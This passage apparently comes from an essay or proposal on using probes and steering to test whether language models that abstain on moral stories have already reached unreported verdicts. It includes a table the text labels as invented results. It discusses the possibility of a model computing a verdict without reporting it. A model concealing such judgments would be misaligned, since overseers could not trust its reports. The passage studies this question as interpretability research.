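4. Apply the probe to the stories on which the model abstained, and check whether its predictions match the forced verdicts.
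5. Steer the model towards answering, and check whether the verdicts this releases also match.

Getting enough abstentions may be difficult. Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely chose to flip a coin to decide between kidney patients, and Kumaran and colleagues left a Llama model out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The instruction about thresholds had little effect on Gemma until Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases of it.

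The probe also needs a baseline, because a model's internal activity contains so much information about the story that a probe might predict the likely verdict even if the model had not reached one. A separate classifier given only the text would show how well the story alone predicts the forced verdict. The invented results below are for 200 abstentions.

| Explanation | Forced verdict survives rewording | Probe predicts forced verdict | Text-only classifier predicts it |
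|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict already computed | 95% | 90% | 70% |
| Answer made on the spot | 95% | 71% | 70% |
| No stable answer | 55% | 52% | 51% |

Forced choice alone can't separate the first two rows, but the probe can, because with 200 abstentions its results of 90% and 71% have margins of error of about four and six percentage points, respectively. A failed probe would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model might encode its verdict in a way a simple classifier can't read.

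A successful probe might still have detected only a leaning, which is compatible with suspended judgment. To check this, the researchers would need to compare the signal's strength on abstained and answered stories. If it were about equal, the model would probably have reached a verdict without reporting it. If it were much weaker on the abstained stories, the model would be more like a person who leans towards calling the lie wrong but hasn't decided.
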